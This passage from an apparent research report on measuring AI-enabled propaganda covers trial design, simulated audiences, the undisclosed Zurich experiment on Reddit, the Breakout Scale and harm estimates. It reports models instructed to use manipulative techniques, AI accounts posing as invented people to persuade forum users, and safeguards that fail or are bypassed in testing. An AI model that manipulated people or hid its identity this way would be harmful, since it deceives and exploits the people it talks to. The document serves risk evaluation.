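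An effective sample of 580 is enough only for large effects. If about 18% of readers believe the rumour, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points between operators with and without AI, at the usual 5% significance level. Under the guidelines' stricter threshold, that rises to about 12 points. The trial would probably miss the 4-point difference in the made-up results. Detecting it would take roughly 200 operators and 10,000 readers at the usual level, or 340 operators and 17,000 readers at the stricter one. These reader counts include only people whose feeds have no moderator.

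Showing that moderation changes the effect of AI is harder still, because testing whether one factor alters the effect of another takes an estimated four times the sample, according to the guidelines. Comparing the same operator's posts with and without a moderator helps, because the operator's talent then affects both sides equally.

### Cost and ethics

A trial of this size would be expensive for a survey but not for an uplift study. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, 17,000 readers would cost about $41,000. Ju and Aral paid participants $9 for about 46 minutes, so two hours from each of 340 operators would cost roughly $8,000. Moderators, raters and staff would add to these costs. By comparison, Hong and colleagues scheduled 39 four-hour laboratory sessions for each of 153 people, or nearly 24,000 hours in total. Showing each reader several rumours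 by different operators would also yield more answers for the same money.

Skilled operators would cost more, but results from cheaper ones may be wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend starting from an explicit threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they have. To model a foreign influence operation, a trial might recruit people writing in their second language, who probably gain more from AI than fluent writers do. The trial should also include posts that an AI wrote without an operator. This group would cost little and would show whether the operators add anything.

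The main ethical objection is that the trial deliberately misleads people. Gressel and colleagues also deceived participants, and their ethics board approved this because the risks were minimal and telling participants in advance would have ruined the experiment. They screened volunteers for distress, monitored the conversations, set rules for stopping, and explained everything at the end. They reported no harm to participants. In a mock feed, researchers can also make sure that the rumours are not about real people and that no post leaves the study. They should check later that readers no longer believe the rumour, since corrections often only partly work.

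Using harmless material limits what the trial can show. People may believe a rumour about a library more readily than one about a politician they admire, and no ethical trial could test sexual deepfakes of real people. A model that would refuse to write election lies may still write the library rumour, so the trial measures how much the model could help, and a separate misuse evaluation has to test its safeguards. The two results can differ widely, but safeguards do not always hold. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information.

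### New models and defenders who adapt

Developers release models faster than researchers finish trials. Hong and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February. Zhang and colleagues had to add a new model halfway through theirs. The 2026 guidelines recommend recording the exact version of the model, but acknowledge that this does not solve the problem.

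Researchers can reuse part of a two-stage trial when a new model appears, which makes the delay less serious. The posts that operators wrote without AI do not go out of date, so researchers can store them, recruit new operators to work with the new model, and show both sets of posts to new readers. Both groups of readers have to be new, because public attitudes to AI may have changed since the first trial. Online readers can respond within days, so recruiting and supervising the operators would take most of the time.

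Defenders improve with experience too. A moderator who has never seen a campaign may miss posts that an experienced one would catch, so a trial with one round may understate what moderation can do. Operators also learn which posts survive. Researchers can let both sides learn by running several rounds, as Lim and colleagues did in their game, and reporting the marginal effect of AI in each. If the effect falls from 4 points to 1 as the moderators gain experience, the danger is greatest when a technique is new, but if it stays at 4, experience alone is not protecting readers.

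Researchers could also randomise moderators' access to AI, which would show whether the same model helps defenders as much as it helps operators. A model that adds 4 points when only the operators have it might add nothing when both sides do. However, a few rounds cannot reproduce a society's slower responses, such as a new law or a platform redesigning its feed. The estimate applies to the defenders tested, so researchers would need to repeat the trial when moderation practices change as well as when a new model appears.

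## Simulated audiences, field experiments and monitoring after release

A trial with a mock feed takes weeks or months, and it can't show how many people a real campaign would reach. To study what happens after a model produces an output, evaluators can also have language models play the audience, run field experiments, or monitor how people misuse a model after its release.

| Source | What it can measure | When the results arrive | How it fails |
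|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated audience | How a model behaves in long conversations, and which messages deserve a test on people | Within hours or days, before release | Simulated people react differently from real ones |
| Field experiment | Changes in belief or action among people going about their lives | After months | Effects are often too small to detect, and ethics rules out the most serious harms |
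| Monitoring | Real campaigns, their channels and sometimes their reach | After the public has seen the content | Investigators miss campaigns and have no control group |

### Language models as the audience

To simulate one user, researchers give a language model a description of a person and have it reply as that person would. To simulate a network, they create hundreds of these characters and show each one a feed. Each character posts, shares and follows others, which changes what the rest see next. Researchers can then release a rumour, add a moderator and rerun the simulation without misleading any real people.

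Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a network of this kind for *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). Its simulated users sorted into partisan groups, and a few accounts attracted most of the attention, as happens on real platforms. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because much simpler models with no language can produce the same patterns. A simulation could reproduce them and still mispredict how many people would believe a particular forgery.

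A stricter test compares simulated people with the real people they imitate. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, did this using models that had detailed information about each participant. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their simulated twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, which is a serious flaw for research on propaganda, where the harm may come from a small minority who react strongly.

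Akbulut and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether a model manipulates simulated people as often as real ones. Alongside their experiments with human participants, they had Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy with a second model. The second model played a person who knew either little or a lot about the subject and was inclined either to accept or to resist the chatbot's advice.

| Instructions to Gemini 3 Pro | Replies with a manipulative cue, real people | Replies with a manipulative cue, simulated people |
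|---|---|---|
| Persuade, using manipulative techniques | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Persuade, without deceiving | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation more than doubled the rate of manipulation in both conditions. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. But the comparison may not be quite fair, because the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read its replies.

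The simulation was better at showing the effect of the instructions. Telling the model to manipulate multiplied the rate by 3.4 with real people and by 2.9 with simulated ones. A tester could therefore use a small human study to correct a large simulated one. With manipulative instructions, the human rate was 0.47 times the simulated rate. Multiplying the simulated rate without those instructions, 22.3%, by 0.47 predicts a human rate of 10.5%, much closer to the measured 8.8%. This is a single check on one model and one topic, so the correction might fail elsewhere.

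More simulated conversations would have reduced the random error but not the bias. The count of cues is also uncertain, because the model that judged the replies was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones, where people often disagreed too.

These simulated conversations measured how often the model tried to manipulate, not whether anyone changed their mind. Simulations are therefore most useful for finding problems early and choosing what to test on people. They can't show how many people a message would reach, because the researchers decide how many characters see it.

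### What 49 campaign experiments found

Field experiments measure people who have other things to do and who also hear opposing messages. *The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, covers 40 earlier field experiments and nine new ones of their own. In both sets, the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero.

By contrast, a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 9 points in the *Science* experiment. The two kinds of study differ in what they measure as well as where, so the contrast doesn't show that the whole 9 points disappears outside the laboratory. Most voters in a general election rely on party labels, and changing their opinion about one policy may not change their vote. Campaigns did better in primaries and in votes on specific proposals, where party labels give less guidance.

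Kalla and Broockman found two rare circumstances in which campaigns did persuade people in general elections. In one, the campaign contacted voters long before polling day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it faded. This timing resembles that of a laboratory study, which suggests that part of the gap between laboratory and field results comes from when researchers measure the effect.

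The other exception was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked unusually hard to find voters who might be persuaded. AI could make that search cheaper, so the average effect may not be zero for campaigns that use it well. None of the 49 experiments involved a chatbot, and they can't be used to reduce every laboratory result by the same amount.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

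Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in a study. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, a summary of the study, reports that the researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best. In one of three conditions, a model also guessed the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, so that the reply could be tailored to them.

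The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, and those from a model trained on the forum's successful comments 9%. Comments by ordinary users earned one 3% of the time. The researchers put the personalised replies in the 99th percentile of users and reported that nobody on the forum had raised concerns that the comments came from AI.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but they didn't randomize whether a post got a human or an AI reply, and they chose posts that fell within the models' knowledge. They also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478. If all the deleted posts counted as failures, and the three groups were equal in size, the AI's average success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. The human rate might fall too. Giving a delta is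 also a public courtesy, not only a report of belief, and people on this forum had asked to be persuaded.

Forum members didn't mention AI, but some may have suspected it and kept quiet because the forum's rules discourage accusing other members of arguing in bad faith.

The moderators revealed the experiment in late April 2025. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had asked the moderators or the members for consent. Some of the accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Many members were angry that they had confided in a machine or argued with one. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication of the results. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

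The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks small. As criticism grew, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance.

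The researchers had planned to tell the community once the experiment ended, and they checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. Neither measure let people choose whether to take part, whereas the volunteers in the scam study by Gressel and colleagues had at least agreed to join a study.

Researchers can run ethical field experiments by randomising protection instead of harm. For example, a platform could send a random half of suspicious posts to moderators within an hour and review the rest at the usual speed. The difference in views and shares would show how much faster moderation reduces the posts' spread, and nobody would see more propaganda than usual. Such an experiment measures exposure and institutional response well, but it needs the platform's cooperation and can't test an unreleased model.

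### The Breakout Scale

After release, evaluators can study real campaigns. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, Brookings Institution, 2020) sets out a way to compare influence operations as soon as they appear. Investigators rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve or whether it changed minds, so the scale records where the content spread.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
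| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

In its October 2026 report, for example, OpenAI rated the Russian group Category 5 on the scale. It named the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed research centre that the group ran in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The centre's local employees apparently did genuine research and didn't know they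 were working for Russians.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes one recording that circulated in Bolivia during anti-government protests in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In Ecuador, the group spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

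If these recordings had stayed on social media, the operation would have been in Category 3 at most. Press coverage of the forged email to Peruvian schools took it to Category 4, and the Polish politician's reaction took it to Category 5. It arguably reached Category 6, because a school reportedly held the event the email demanded, which is a concrete action. But a cautious investigator might discount the event, given the group's habit of exaggerating.

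The categories aren't evenly spaced, so a Category 5 operation hasn't done five times as much harm as a Category 1 operation. They also mix an operation's success with the defence against it. Johnson treats fact-checks and official denials as signs that a story has broken out, but a quick denial may be why the story did little damage.

The scale suits operations that depend on reaching a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for those that don't, such as fake accounts that slowly build relationships within a community. Harassment is another example. In June 2026, OpenAI described operators who wanted to generate insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The model refused to write personal attacks, but if it had complied, the insults could have frightened Li into silence even if nobody else had read them.

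### Missed operations and developers' interests

A developer sees only part of most operations. OpenAI says that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how the group behind that operation, which OpenAI had exposed in 2024, returned and tried to make videos with other companies' tools.

Detection can also depend on luck. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a Chinese effort to silence critics that involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned of the effort because one person used ChatGPT to polish reports about it. If that person had used a Chinese model for the reports too, OpenAI might not have discovered the effort.

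Developers could estimate how many operations they miss by comparing lists. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two companies find n₁ and n₂ operations, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

OpenAI has exposed 30 operations. Suppose another company has found 20, six of which are among OpenAI's 30. The estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 6, or 100, of which the two companies have found 44 and missed 56. The formula assumes that an operation caught by one company is no more or less likely to be caught by the other. If both companies tend to catch the same careless operators, the true total is higher. Operators who use only their own models appear on neither list, so the estimate may leave them out.

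Developers also have an interest in reporting low ratings, which suggest that their products did little damage, and they choose which cases to publish and how to rate them. Ben Nimmo, who designed the scale, has investigated influence operations for OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* said that the operations the company had found did not seem to have gained meaningful reach or engagement from its services. That is a claim about marginal risk, but nobody could observe how the same operations would have done without ChatGPT.

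One operation that OpenAI rated targeted the company itself. A network of accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, and OpenAI placed the activity in Category 1 because it found no spread beyond X. OpenAI had a reason to report that an attack on its reputation had failed, but the rating may well be right, since most of the posts it found drew little or no engagement.

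Developers also have reasons to give high ratings. A company can gain credit for catching a dangerous operation, and OpenAI presents its investigations as a defence of democratic AI. It also published the Category 5 rating, even though it reflects badly on its product. Outsiders could check the ratings more easily if developers released the posts, dates and view counts. In October, OpenAI didn't name the outlets that had published the Iranian group's articles, so journalists had to identify some of them.

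### From a capability score to a range of harm

All these kinds of evidence can go into one estimate. Suppose that a developer is about to release a chatbot and wants to know how many people a covert group could turn against a public policy with it. The calculation uses the product model, with an extra factor for capability:

harm = capability score × effect per conversation × number of conversations × share of damage not averted

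**Capability score.** In tests with its safeguards bypassed, the model argues the assigned side to the end in 80% to 95% of conversations. This range is made up.

**Audience trial.** The effect comes from the policy experiment by Akbulut and colleagues. Among people who initially opposed the model's position, 232 of 508 (45.7%) switched sides after talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been instructed to manipulate them, compared with 174 of 553 (31.5%) who read one-sided cards instead. The difference of 14.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 20.0) therefore measures only what the chatbot adds to one-sided reading.

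**Exposure.** The group holds between 1,000 and 100,000 conversations with people who disagree with it. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation on Meta. At that price, the conversations would cost between $3,680 and $368,000, a plausible range of budgets for a covert campaign.

**Response.** Platforms and fact-checkers leave between 25% and 100% of the damage in place. This is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

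Multiplying the four lowest values gives 17 people, and multiplying the four highest gives 19,000. This spread is too wide because the four inputs are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. A better method treats each range as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale and assumes that the inputs are independent. The midpoint of each range is then the geometric mean of its low and high values.

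In base-10 logarithms, the distance from midpoint to end is 0.04 for capability, 0.19 for the effect, 1 for exposure and 0.30 for the response. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.06, or a factor of about 11.5. The product of the midpoints is 565 people, and dividing and multiplying it by that factor gives a range of about 49 to 6,500.

| Input | Low | Midpoint | High | Range of harm if this input were known exactly |
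|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 80% | 87% | 95% | 49 to 6,500 |
| Effect per conversation, in points | 8.4 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 51 to 6,300 |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 250 to 1,300 |
| Share of damage not averted | 25% | 50% | 100% | 54 to 5,900 |

Exposure accounts for 89% of the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, and the capability score for about 0.1%. A perfect capability test would therefore leave the range almost unchanged, while knowing the number of conversations would reduce the ratio of its highest to lowest value from about 130 to about 5. These shares depend on the assumed ranges. If the developer already knew that the group would hold between 5,000 and 20,000 conversations, exposure and response would contribute equally to the uncertainty.

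The estimate counts people who have switched sides right after a conversation. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, only 1.9 of the AI's 12.9 points remained five to ten months later. If the effect in this estimate faded by the same proportion, about 7 to 960 people would change sides lastingly.

The developer can narrow the range after release. Suppose three months later it finds and bans a group that has held 3,000 conversations. If it is sure it has caught every such group, the estimate becomes 75 to 390 people. If it may have caught as little as a tenth of the activity, the true number of conversations could be from 3,000 to 30,000, and the estimate widens to between 130 and 2,200 people. The developer would then learn more from comparing its list of banned operations with another company's than from running a second persuasion test.
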